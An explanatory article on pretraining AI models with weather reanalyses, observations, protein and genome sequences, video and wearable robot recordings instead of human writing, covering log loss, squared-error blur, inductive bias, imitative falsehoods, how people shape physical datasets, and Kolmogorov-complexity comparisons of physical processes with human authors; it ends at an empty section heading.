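# Pretraining on Sensor, Video and Scientific Measurement Data Rather Than Human Writing

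## What a predictor learns from its data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making most large AI models. Developers take a large body of data, hide part of it, and have the model predict the hidden part from the rest. After each attempt, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the next prediction slightly better. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 receives the start of a text passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nobody has to label the data, because the rest of the passage contains the answer. Researchers call a large pretrained model a foundation model if they mean to adapt it to many tasks.

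The same procedure works on physical data, meaning instrument recordings of a physical or biological process. Video models predict missing frames, and models of genomes and proteins predict missing letters in a sequence. Weather models are the most developed case. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026), such a model typically takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state some hours later, commonly six to twelve. It then starts the next step from its own prediction, and continues this way out to a week or more. It learns mostly from reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that blend observations with a physics-based forecast model.

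Text reflects what people choose to write down, including their mistakes. A pressure reading depends much less on what anyone believes about the weather. Whether a model trained on pressure readings is therefore free of human expectations, and perhaps also of human limits, depends on what it learns from the data and what was built into it beforehand.

### Log loss

A language model does not output a single next word. It outputs a probability for every possible token, and training scores the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. The score is the log loss:

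loss = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. The loss is 1 bit if p is 1/2, 2 bits if p is 1/4, and about 10 bits if p is 1/1000. The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

The loss is measured in bits because it is also the approximate length of the compressed data. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains the connection through arithmetic coding, which turns any predictor into a compressor. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each symbol, multiplies the interval's width by the probability the predictor gave that symbol. A passage with total probability p ends in an interval of width p, and identifying that interval takes about −log₂ p bits. Training a model to lower its log loss therefore trains it to compress its data.

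Delétang and colleagues used compression to test how well a text model predicts other kinds of data. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, which are specialised formats for images and audio. These figures leave out the size of the model. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, counting the parameters makes a compressed gigabyte about fourteen times larger than the original. Small models trained only on Wikipedia text roughly doubled the size of the photographs. Training on text therefore does not by itself prepare a model for images, though training on a very large and varied body of text seems to.

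A model's log loss is lowest when it reproduces the distribution of its training data, provided it can represent that distribution (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, *Learning Universal Predictors*, 2024). Suppose that three quarters of the passages with a certain beginning continue with A and one quarter with B. Whether or not A is true, a model that gives A a probability of 3/4 and B 1/4 has the lowest average loss, 0.81 bits, which is irreducible. A model that splits its probability evenly has an average loss of 1 bit, and one that puts 99% on A has 1.67 bits, because its loss is so large when B occurs.

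### Squared error

Measurements are usually numbers on a continuous scale, such as temperature or brightness, and many models of physical data output one number for each place and time rather than a distribution over possible values. Developers often train these models to minimize squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted and actual values.

If a model must predict a single value for an uncertain quantity, its expected squared error is the variance of the quantity plus the squared distance between the prediction and the mean. The model cannot change the variance, so its best prediction is the mean, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015) contains the simplest case, a pixel that will take one of two values with equal probability. If the values are 0 and 1, predicting 0.5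 always gives a squared error of 0.25, while predicting 1 gives an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Predicting 0.5 therefore gives a lower average error even if the pixel is never grey. Over a whole frame this produces blur, which grows the further ahead the model predicts.

Absolute error, the other common choice, leads to the median. If a day has a 30% chance of 20 mm of rain and a 70% chance of none, squared error favours a forecast of 6 mm, which matches neither outcome, and absolute error favours a forecast of no rain. Beucler and colleagues point out that a weather model that puts a sharp front in slightly the wrong place is penalized twice, once where the front should have been and once where the model put it, so a smooth forecast scores better than a realistic one that is a little off. Newer systems, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, avoid the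 averaging by producing many separate samples of the possible future.

The scoring rule alone can remove storms from a forecast, even if the recordings contained them and the model learned about them. This matters for any comparison between kinds of data.

### Inductive bias and the learned distribution

Researchers use the word "prior" for two different things, and arguments about physical data often slide from one to the other.

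Inductive bias is what a learner tends to conclude where its data do not settle the answer. No learner can do without it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why with a small example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0, on the assumption that it returns whatever it receives. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they divide evenly over the 19 possible answers for 0. One of them, the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19, returns 9 for 0. The observations do not favour 0 over 9, so a learner that prefers 0 does so because of its inductive bias.

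Experience with earlier problems does not remove the need for an inductive bias, Ebtekar and colleagues argue, because applying a lesson from old problems to a new one also goes beyond the data. A neural network's inductive bias comes from its architecture and training algorithm, which are set before it processes any examples.

A predictor learns from its data which continuations are common and which are rare. According to *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), trained language models encode the general frequency of each token along a single direction in their internal representations. In Pythia, a family of openly released models, this encoding was essentially absent before training and appeared within a few thousand training steps.

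The distribution a model learns can override the task in its prompt. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that language models not yet trained to follow instructions give heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% when asked for a coin flip, even if the prompt describes a coin with a different bias. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025), Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 count rows of identical letters. It did well when the answer was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, and scored 0% at most other lengths. When asked to decode a cipher in which each letter stood for the one before it, the model worked out every letter of "infidel" correctly and then wrote "infield". Telling the model not to rely on prior knowledge greatly improved some of these results, which suggests that it had computed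 the right answer but output a more common one instead.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) come close to separating the effects of inductive bias and human text in *Learning to Learn a Language*. They pretrained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion tokens containing no human language. Each training sequence came from a different small random program, in which a few dozen variables update one another by randomly drawn rules. They then froze the parameters and had the model predict Wikipedia articles in six languages. Its loss began at 8 bits per byte, which is chance level, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes of a language. So a model can start with no expectations about human writing and learn many from the text it is reading.

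Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random programs by how well the resulting model did on real languages, so human text did shape the model, if only through that choice. Ebtekar and colleagues object to attributing the results of any experiment of this type to the data alone. Training on synthetic sequences does not determine how the model behaves on new inputs, and when it generalises well, this is partly due to the network's inductive bias.

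The distinction between a model's bias and what it learned from data becomes relative once the model moves on to a new task, because what it learned in pretraining acts as its bias from then on. The choice of pretraining data could therefore affect how the model learns every later task.

### The human-data prior

The human-data prior is the distribution a model learns from human writing. It favours what a person would plausibly have written. This usually works well because people write down many true things, but it causes errors where common belief differs from fact.

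*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested the language models of the time on 817 questions of this kind. When asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that they may develop arthritis, a popular misconception that it repeated because people write it. The paper uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false statement that is likely under the training distribution, and distinguishes it from an ordinary failure to learn. GPT-3 also gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. That mistake isn't common in human text, so a better fit to the data should remove it, whereas a better fit makes an imitative falsehood more likely. In the earlier example, if A is a myth that three quarters of the passages repeat, the model with the lowest loss gives it a probability of 3/4.

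Larger language models tended to be less truthful than smaller ones on a set of questions that Lin and colleagues published in 2021. Asked about a smashed mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that one can't see anything in it any more, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. The test overstates how often such models were wrong in general, because the researchers wrote the questions to provoke errors and dropped many that GPT-3 had answered correctly.

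In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed the open model OLMo3 through pretraining. They showed it examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested it on common misconceptions and on truths that sound false, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The model's success at this came and went as training continued. On another test in the same suite, simple subtraction with a misleading pattern in the examples, the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 81% to 0% and returned to almost 82% within about 40 billion tokens. Larger models did better across the suite but showed the same swings on harder tasks. It seems that pretraining on text can build representations of both what is true and what merely sounds true, and that which one determines the answer can change during training.

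Training can fail to weed out errors that follow a consistent pattern. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, put 59% of its probability on the correct solution, where copying frequencies would give 50%. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and most of the shortfall below half came from differences in length. This fits the knuckle example, since a misconception is also a consistent pattern that many people repeat. However, the study is one author's preprint on artificial mathematics, and the models did favor the correct solution over one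 false rule that was constructed differently. Krestnikov also withdraws his earlier explanation that models favor truth because it compresses better, since two experiments he built to show this turned out to measure something else.

All of this also applies to models trained on physical data. A weather model trained on a few decades of weather makes predictions that reflect those decades. It learns a distribution as a language model does, but from physical data instead of text.

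### Kolmogorov complexity and universal induction

Comparing a physical process with a human author as a source of data requires some measure of how complicated a source is. The usual theoretical one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the string, p a program, ℓ(p) its length in bits, and U the computer that runs it. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because one line of code prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. Switching to another general-purpose computer changes K by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the string. No algorithm can calculate K for every string, so in practice people work with upper bounds.

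A string with low complexity can still be hard for an actual model to predict. A short program can generate the digits of π, but when Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave their model a million of them in binary, its loss stayed at one bit per digit, no better than chance. On the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, which also has a short rule, its loss fell to 0.04 bits.

Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, turns the preference for short programs into an ideal predictor. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

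M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability of a next symbol is M for the sequence with that symbol added, divided by M for the sequence without it. Suppose the data so far are 0101010101, a 20-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 35-bit program prints 01 five times and then only ones. Both programs fit the data, but the shorter one has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight, so the ideal predictor expects a 0. If a 1 arrives instead, the shorter program no longer fits the data. According to Grau-Moya and colleagues, when a deterministic program generates the data, the total number of wrong predictions stays below that program's length in bits.

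Universal induction would need unlimited computation, so no one can run it. It is useful as a reference point because its starting expectations contain no human text. Those expectations do depend on the choice of computer, which determines how long each program is, and critics have long objected that this choice is arbitrary. Ebtekar and colleagues accept the point and measure program length relative to the information a learner already has, which may be little more than basic computing operations for an untrained network but includes the training data for a pretrained one. They also cite evidence, which they describe as preliminary, that neural networks tend to favour short programs. If that is right, part of what a model concludes from physical data comes from this tendency rather than from the physics or from people.

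### Three questions about physical data

Pretraining on physical data removes human writing from the input, but it may not fully remove the human-data prior, because people still build the instruments and decide what to record.

Pretraining on sensor, video and scientific measurement data instead of human writing could raise or lower the limit on what a model can do. Human text might cap a model near the level of its authors. It might also be the most concentrated record of useful knowledge, and a model that never learns from it would have to rediscover a great deal of it.

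Pretraining on sensor, video and scientific measurement data could make a model's behaviour easier or harder to foresee. Physical laws are regular, and people can check predictions against them. But people often recognise the mistakes of a model that learned from human writing, because they have made the same mistakes.

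## How measurements become training data, and where people shape them

Somebody has to make several decisions between an instrument and a training set. One person sites the weather station or points the camera, and another throws out readings that look wrong. Human influence on physical data enters in four steps, ordered here by how close they come to human writing:

1. People choose what to measure and which measurements to keep.
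2. Programs that people wrote calculate part of the data.
3. The instruments record people, so the data contain human behaviour.
4. Human language joins the recordings as captions, instructions or labels.

Weather data involve only the choices and the programs, whereas some recordings for training robots involve all four.

### ERA5 and data assimilation

Many AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces. ERA5 describes the atmosphere for every hour from 1950 onwards, on a grid with points about 31 km apart and 137 levels from the ground upwards. No network of instruments measures all of those points, so ECMWF fills the gaps through data assimilation, the blending step of a reanalysis. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure.

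The system works through the past in windows of 12 hours. A short forecast from the previous window supplies a first estimate of the atmosphere, known as the background. From this estimate the system calculates what each instrument should have measured, for example how much radiation a satellite should have received at a certain wavelength, and compares the result with the actual measurement. It then adjusts the state at the start of the window until the weather that follows from it fits both the background and the observations as well as possible. The adjusted weather becomes the record, and a new short forecast carries it into the next window. Leaving out a term that corrects instrument biases, the quantity that the system minimizes is:

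J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ (y − H(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(x))

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, x_b the background and y the observations. H calculates what the instruments would measure if the state were x, running the forecast model forward to the time of each observation. B and R describe the expected errors of the background and the observations, so they determine how much each one influences the result.

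Suppose the forecast gives 10 °C for a grid point, with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer there reads 13 °C. A single thermometer can differ a lot from the average over its surroundings, so its typical error might be 2 °C. J is then lowest at 10.6 °C, so the record would contain that value. Without the thermometer, it would contain the forecast value of 10 °C.

ERA5 contains far more values than the observations used to produce it. ECMWF's system took in about 0.75 million observations a day in 1979 and around 24 million a day by January 2019. ERA5's 31 km grid has roughly 530,000 columns of atmosphere, and temperature, humidity and two wind components at 137 levels make about 290 million values an hour, or 7 billion a day. That is about 300 values for every observation in 2019 and more than 9,000 in 1979. These ratios overstate the forecast model's share, since neighbouring values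 are closely related and one observation corrects many of them. But where instruments were sparse, as in the Southern Hemisphere in the 1950s, the forecast model must have supplied most of the record.

ECMWF's staff also decide which observations to use. Their exclusion list removes certain satellite channels, stuck pressure sensors and wind measurements at 10 metres over land, among others. An automatic check compares each remaining observation with the background forecast and can reject it if the difference is too large. This protects the record from broken instruments, but it also means that the forecast model affects which observations are used to correct it, and a correct reading that is far from the forecast may be rejected. Other measurements are corrected and kept. For example, aircraft thermometers at cruising height read about 0.2 °C too warm on average, so the system estimates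 a bias for each type of aircraft.

Part of the forecast model is well-tested physics, such as the equations of fluid motion. Other parts are approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as thunderstorm clouds, and scientists revise them from time to time. One revision between ERA-Interim and its successor, ERA5, moved the daily peak of rainfall over land from noon to late afternoon. An AI model trained on the older data would probably have learned that rain over land peaks at noon. Hersbach and colleagues report a jump in ERA5's stratospheric temperatures on 1 January 2000, when production switched to a different estimate of the background's errors. Nothing in the data marks this jump as an artefact.

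*Towards a Foundation Model for the Martian Atmosphere* (Roy, Nair and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this dependence that a model trained on a reanalysis learns the dynamics of the reanalysis rather than those of the real system, and that any imperfection in the dataset limits how well the model can perform. Mars is an extreme case because its observations come almost entirely from orbiting spacecraft, the continuous record covers eight Mars years (about fifteen Earth years), and the reanalyses depend so heavily on their simulators that they differ noticeably from one another.

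An AI model trained on reanalysis data can, however, forecast better than the simulator that helped make the data. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced one that outperformed the most accurate operational forecasts of its type on 90% of 1,380 measures. This is possible because assimilation pulls the record back towards the observations in every window, so ten days of ERA5 follow the real weather much more closely than a ten-day forecast does. A model trained on ERA5 can therefore learn to avoid some of the simulator's errors, but not those that few observations contradicted.

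The human influence in ERA5 comes from scientists' equations and error estimates, which they can check against measurements. It therefore differs from the human-data prior of a language model.

### Forecasting without a reanalysis

Some developers have removed the simulator from training. ECMWF's GraphDOP learns from satellite radiation measurements and on-the-spot readings, such as those from weather balloons. Given the time, place and viewing angle of a future observation, it predicts what the instrument will measure. Researchers still decide which instruments it learns from. For *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), they used only a selection, recorded between 2013 and the start of 2022, because they were studying the model's internal representation rather than trying to get the best forecasts. GraphDOP helped inspire *OCELOT* (2026), a model run on the computers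 of the US weather agency NOAA. OCELOT's developers used fields from a physics-based model only for comparison. Google's *WeatherNext 3* (2026) adds raw observations to a global model to improve its resolution and performance.

A system that forecasts from observations may also have been trained on other data. *Aardvark weather* (2024) presented a system that goes from raw observations to a finished forecast in about one second on four graphics processors. ECMWF's physics-based forecast takes about 1,000 node-hours, where a node is one machine in a supercomputer. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most systems covering the whole forecasting process still used reanalyses in training, and so inherited the biases of the underlying simulators.

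Zhao and colleagues' own system, ObsCast, uses no output from a physics-based model at any stage. An analysis model takes satellite, radar and station measurements and learns to reproduce what weather stations recorded. It works the same way for every grid cell, including those without a station, so it can produce a complete map for each hour. These maps become the training targets for a second model, which forecasts up to 18 hours ahead. ObsCast covers one region at a time, first the contiguous United States and then Europe.

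At American stations that the researchers had kept out of training, the maps' errors were between 2.9% (for dew point) and 31.5% (for humidity) lower than those of NOAA's hourly analysis. The forecasts had lower errors than NOAA's regional physics-based model for most variables and lead times, though ObsCast was slightly less accurate on temperature after 14 hours. It also did worse along the Canadian border because it had no continuous information about weather arriving from outside the region. The comparison somewhat favours ObsCast, which both learned from stations and was tested on them, so it could pick up the peculiarities of station readings. But the physics-based model also had a known bias towards too much wind, which ObsCast avoided because it did not learn from that model's output.

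Zhao and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that global models that learn only from observations lagged significantly behind operational physics-based forecasts and typically worked at a resolution of around 100 km. At that time, removing the human-written model still reduced accuracy at the global scale. Even without that model, people had still decided where to put the stations and which wavelengths the satellites should measure.

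### Proteins, earthquakes and heartbeats

Protein structures involve the same two kinds of human influence as weather maps, though they seem further from human judgement. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive from which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned, holds more than 200,000 experimentally determined structures. Most come from X-ray crystallography, which works only if the protein forms a crystal. Proteins in cell membranes often don't crystallise, and flexible stretches of a protein tend to leave no clear signal. Laboratories also prefer to study proteins that matter for medicine, so the archive is not a representative sample of all proteins.

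Crystallographers also infer the positions of atoms. The experiment yields a pattern of scattered X-rays, from which they calculate a map of where the electrons are. They then fit atoms into the map with software that keeps the lengths and angles of chemical bonds close to standard values. Where the map is blurred, the fitted positions depend more on these standard values, much as ERA5 depends more on its forecast model where observations are sparse.

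People shape sequence databases mainly by choosing which species to sequence. Biologists have sequenced humans, crops, disease-causing microbes and common laboratory organisms such as the bacterium *E. coli* many times, and most other organisms rarely or never. This imbalance affects what protein models learn. Most protein sequences in the databases are predictions made by software that finds genes in DNA and translates them, and nobody has isolated the proteins themselves.

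People have less influence over what a seismometer records. It measures ground movement continuously, often a hundred times a second. People choose its location, so networks are dense in Japan and California and sparse on the ocean floor. Researchers shape the data more when they choose which parts to train on. They can use only the minutes around earthquakes in an existing catalogue, which limits the training set to events that an analyst or a detection program recognised. Or they can use the continuous stream, which also contains undetected tremors but consists mostly of wind, traffic and ocean waves.

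Wearable health sensors also produce continuous streams, but they measure a person. A typical watch shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. The manufacturer's software turns this signal into a heart rate, and combines it with movement data to estimate sleep. A model trained on these estimates instead of the light signal learns partly from that software. Both kinds of data come from people who bought a watch and kept it charged, and both reflect their habits. Months of step counts, for example, are shaped by social schedules such as weekends and office hours as much as by the body.

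### Video and recordings of people

A camera measures light, but a person usually decides where to point it and when to stop recording. People then edit the footage and decide whether to upload it. Developers who collect online videos for training typically split them at the cuts and remove clips with little movement or poor image quality.

Uploading skews the sample toward unusual events. A robotics group at the University of Southern California argues that people mostly share what is interesting, meaning events that are improbable for people in general but more probable for the person sharing them. Dull everyday tasks are therefore rare online, though they are common in life. Suppose a waiter drops a tray on one trip in 1,000, and people upload one in ten of the drops but only one in 10,000 of the uneventful trips. About half of the uploaded clips then show a drop. A model that reproduces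 the distribution of its training data would give a waiter with a tray about a 50% chance of dropping it, even if every frame shows real physics.

Robots need the missing dull tasks, so companies have begun to record them on purpose. Yan (2026), in *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI*, lists several collections of first-person video. The largest contains 100,000 hours of industrial work by 14,228 people, or about seven hours each. The essay openly advocates this kind of data, arguing that thousands of workers meet more varied situations than a small fleet of robots that operators steer by remote control.

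Generalist, a robotics company, released its GEN-1 model in April 2026. It pretrained the model on more than half a million hours of recordings from low-cost devices that people wore during everyday and industrial activities. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes these "data hands" as wearable pincers that record small movements and images. None of the pretraining data came from robots. To adapt GEN-1 to a task such as folding boxes, Generalist added about one hour of data from the robot itself.

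Generalist reports an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for its previous model and 19% for models without pretraining. The company measured these rates itself on tasks it selected, and it says that other tasks did not reach 99%. Even so, the difference between 19% and 99% suggests that recordings of people contain much of what a robot needs.

Such recordings contain regularities from both physics and human intention. How a cup slides when pushed depends on friction and weight, while whether a person pushes it depends on what they want. GEN-1.5, GEN-1's successor, learned both because it was trained to predict the next action. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes models that the company had adapted only to put a single block into a bowl. Some of them sorted the blocks by colour or category. When a sheet of paper covered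 the bowl, the model could remove it, and sometimes put it back.

The models' few minutes of task data included no tidying, and Generalist sees the behavior as a kind of physical common sense. Hundreds of thousands of hours of people tidying up would be enough to make tidying a likely next action. If that is the explanation, a model can take on human expectations from sensor data without reading about them. But the evidence is a handful of examples, with no measure of how often the behavior occurs, and GEN-1.5 also accepts language input, so text may have played some part.

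### Where language comes in

Text is easy to leave out of some physical data and hard to leave out of others.

| Data | Instruments | Main human choices | Use of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | Satellites, weather balloons, aircraft, buoys, ground stations | Exclusion lists, error estimates, a forecast model that fills the gaps | None |
| Weather observations without reanalysis | The same types of instrument | Which instruments and years to include, where stations stand | None |
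| Protein structures | X-ray detectors, electron microscopes | Which proteins to study, standard bond lengths in the fitting | Usually none |
| Protein and genome sequences | Sequencing machines | Which species to sample, gene-finding software | Usually none; some models accept keywords for a protein's function |
| Seismic recordings | Seismometers | Where to place them, which time windows to keep | Usually none; some training sets rely on earthquake catalogues |
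| Health sensors | Optical and motion sensors | Who wears them, the manufacturer's algorithms | Usually none in pretraining |
| Online video | Cameras | What to film, edit, upload and filter | Captions, text encoders |
| Recordings for GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 | Wearable pincers and cameras | Which activities and places to record, the shape of the device | Language input in GEN-1.5 |

Video models use the most text. Most commercial video generators produce a clip from a written description, so developers train them on clips with captions. Some captions come from the people who uploaded the clips, and others come from an AI model that learned to describe images partly from human writing. A text encoder, usually pretrained on text, converts each caption into numbers that guide the video model, which passes on the distinctions the caption makes. For example, "A man pours water into a glass" names the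 objects and the action but not the flow rate or the angle of the jug, which the model has to work out from the pixels. *Towards General World Model with Natural Language Actions and Video States* (2024) extends this use of text with a model that simulates an environment as video and lets a user direct events in free text as they unfold.

Robot models took on language for a different reason. According to Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, developers for years started from models trained on images and text together, because these already contained general knowledge about objects. Generalist (2026) calls this training a helpful crutch while robot data were scarce, and says it trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch. Nearly all of what GEN-1 learned therefore came from the robot recordings, but these are still recordings of people.

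People can also shape a model after pretraining. Some developers of video generators show people pairs of generated clips, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model towards those choices. Raters can see that a hand has six fingers, but they are less likely to notice that a splash rises too high or a ball falls a little too slowly, and a clip with that mistake can win because it looks better. Training on these ratings moves the model towards what people expect water and balls to do, even where those expectations are wrong.

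## How complex physical processes are compared with human authors

A model trained on text has to learn how people write, while one trained on recordings has to learn how a physical process runs. Which is harder depends on what counts as part of the process and how much computation the learner can do, though physics sounds easier because a thrown ball follows a simpler rule than a novelist does. Algorithmic information theory, the field that Kolmogorov complexity comes from, makes this comparison precise.

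### What it costs not to know the source

Suppose the data come from a source μ, a probability distribution over sequences that some program can compute. Even predictions made using μ itself have a loss, measured in bits, if the source is random. Universal induction predicts without being given μ, and its expected extra loss over the whole sequence is at most about K(μ) bits, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ.

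The proof is short. Universal induction's probability for a sequence, M(x), is a sum over programs. Some of those programs begin with the K(μ) bits that describe the source and continue with the random bits that the source turns into x. These programs alone contribute 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives to x, so:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

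The left side is universal induction's total log loss on x, because M(x) is the product of the probabilities it gave to each symbol. The first term on the right is the total loss from predicting with the source's true probabilities. The inequality holds for every sequence, so it also holds on average. The word "about" allows for a fixed number of bits that depends on the choice of computer. Grau-Moya and colleagues give a version for the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, which add up to at most K(μ) · ln 2 for data of any length.

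If K(μ) is 10,000 bits, the excess averages at most 0.01 bits per symbol over a million symbols and 0.00001 over a billion.

A source can be complex because it takes a lot of information to learn, or because its output is still hard to predict afterwards. A fair coin takes only a few bits to describe, but every toss adds one bit of information, even for someone who knows that the coin is fair. Predicting a machine that prints the same novel over and over requires learning the whole novel, but after that its output adds no new information.

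The bound can fail badly for a model that only approximates universal induction. Suppose a model's total log loss is η bits worse than the ideal predictor's, averaged over sources using universal induction's own weights. Li and Teng (2026) showed that the model's total squared error on one particular source can still reach the order of K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ). If η is 0.001 bits and K(μ) is 20 bits, the second term is about 1,000. A source with a 20-bit program has a weight of roughly one in a million, so large errors on it barely change the average that training minimizes. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, extends the result to agents whose own actions determine what they observe, where a rarely tried action can make the extra error even larger. These are worst cases, and the extra error averaged over all sources is only about η. But a trained network may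 still do poorly on a short law if its training data rarely contained anything like it.

### Law, instrument, starting state and noise

A description of a physical dataset has four parts, and their lengths add up to an upper bound:

K(data) ≤ law + instrument + starting state + noise

A physical law takes a system from its starting state through each later state in turn. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, treats a whole universe this way, so computing a lawful history requires only its first state and the update rule. Noise is information that neither of them contains, so every reading takes extra bits to encode.

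The instrument part describes how a state becomes numbers in a file, including the sampling times, units, rounding and any processing. It can be long. For ERA5, an atmospheric dataset, it would have to include ECMWF's forecast model and error estimates, and so a good deal of human-written code.

The path of a single planet orbiting a star without disturbance has a short description. A raw file of 1,000 samples of the planet's position, each with two 32-bit coordinates, takes up 64,000 bits. A program that calculates positions on an ellipse might take 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits. Its five parameters are the size, elongation and orientation of the ellipse, the starting point, and the period measured in sampling intervals, and at 64 bits each they add 320 bits. The program and parameters together take about 1,900 bits, a thirty-third of the raw file.

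A program that reproduces a planet's recorded positions hardly has to grow as the record gets longer. A tiny error in the period shifts the predicted position a little further on each revolution, so every doubling of the record requires about one more bit of precision. The program must also contain the number of samples, which adds about one more bit per doubling.

English text, by contrast, keeps adding information at a roughly steady rate. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a passage and estimated from their guesses that English carries about one bit per character. Each thousand words, or roughly 6,000 characters including spaces, therefore adds about 6,000 bits.

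| Length of the record | Orbit, raw | Orbit, program and parameters | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 samples or words | 64,000 bits | about 1,900 bits | about 6,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 samples or words | 64 million bits | about 1,900 bits | about 6 million bits |

The figures for English include only what a good predictor cannot foresee. Someone starting from nothing would also have to learn the vocabulary, the grammar and much of what people write about, which Shannon's guessers already knew.

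Comparing a multiplication table written out by a person with a video of smoke favours physics about as strongly as any example could, because a very short program can generate the table.

### Authors are physical too

A novelist's brain obeys the same physical laws as a planet. Schmidhuber points out that brain activity and the sound waves of a conversation are part of the universe's history, so a program that computes that history also computes them. A description of a text would then consist of the physical laws, the universe's starting state, and a pointer to where the text occurs, with no laws specific to the text.

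The pointer is short. The observable universe has a volume of roughly 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so about 330 bits are enough to specify one cubic metre during one second, about as many as it takes to encode 55 words of English. A further program, again the instrument part, would have to read letters from ink or sound. Finding a planet's orbit in a real telescope archive also takes a pointer.

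If this is right, the laws of physics cannot make sensor data simpler than text in any absolute sense, because both descriptions share them.

Chance weakens the argument, because if random events influenced which people were born and what they wrote, the description must record how those events turned out. Schmidhuber proposes computing every possible universe, since a program that runs them all is very short, whereas a program that produces just one noisy history is usually very long. But someone who wants a particular text must then specify which universe it is in. Selecting one item among N generally takes about log₂ N bits, so specifying the universe uses up the bits that the short program saved.

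The length of a pointer also depends on what the reader already has. Ebtekar and colleagues list progressively shorter descriptions of *Hamlet*: the full text, a compressed file for a reader who has the software to open it, a download command for a reader with an internet connection, and the words "Text of Hamlet" for someone who knows the play by heart. They prove that, given the same starting knowledge, another predictor can beat universal induction only to the extent that the predictor's code already contains information about the data.

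An untrained network has no simulated universe in which to locate a sentence, so the shared-universe argument does not help it predict one. For a network trained on a large amount of text, a Shakespeare quotation may well be simpler than a star's position. Whether physics or people are simpler therefore depends partly on the learner.

### Large starting conditions

The orbit had five parameters, but the systems that developers actually train on have enormous numbers of them.

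One hourly snapshot of ERA5 contains 290 million values, or 4.6 billion bits at 16 bits per value. If a very good compressor used the similarity between neighbouring values to shrink the snapshot a hundredfold, the remaining 46 million bits would be enough to encode more than 7 million words of English. The laws of fluid motion do little to shorten the first snapshot, but they greatly reduce the bits needed for the following hours. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, later observations keep adding detail that the first snapshot lacked.

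Genomes are an even clearer case of data that no short law generates. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, or 6.2 billion bits at two bits per letter, though repeated stretches reduce this somewhat. The chemistry is the same in every organism. A human sequence differs from a mouse's because of a very long series of mutations, many of them accidents, and the selection that kept some and removed others.

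Given one human genome, encoding a second takes only about 1% as many bits, because two people's genomes differ at a few million places and each difference takes roughly a dozen bits to record. As in the *Hamlet* example, almost all of the second genome is already in the first.

Physics is simpler than human writing in its laws and in systems with few parts, but an archive of weather or DNA data may not be simpler than an archive of text. Like physical systems, texts have starting conditions of a sort, in their languages and in the events they describe. Nobody has a good estimate of how many bits it would take to specify these.

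### Laws that take too long to compute

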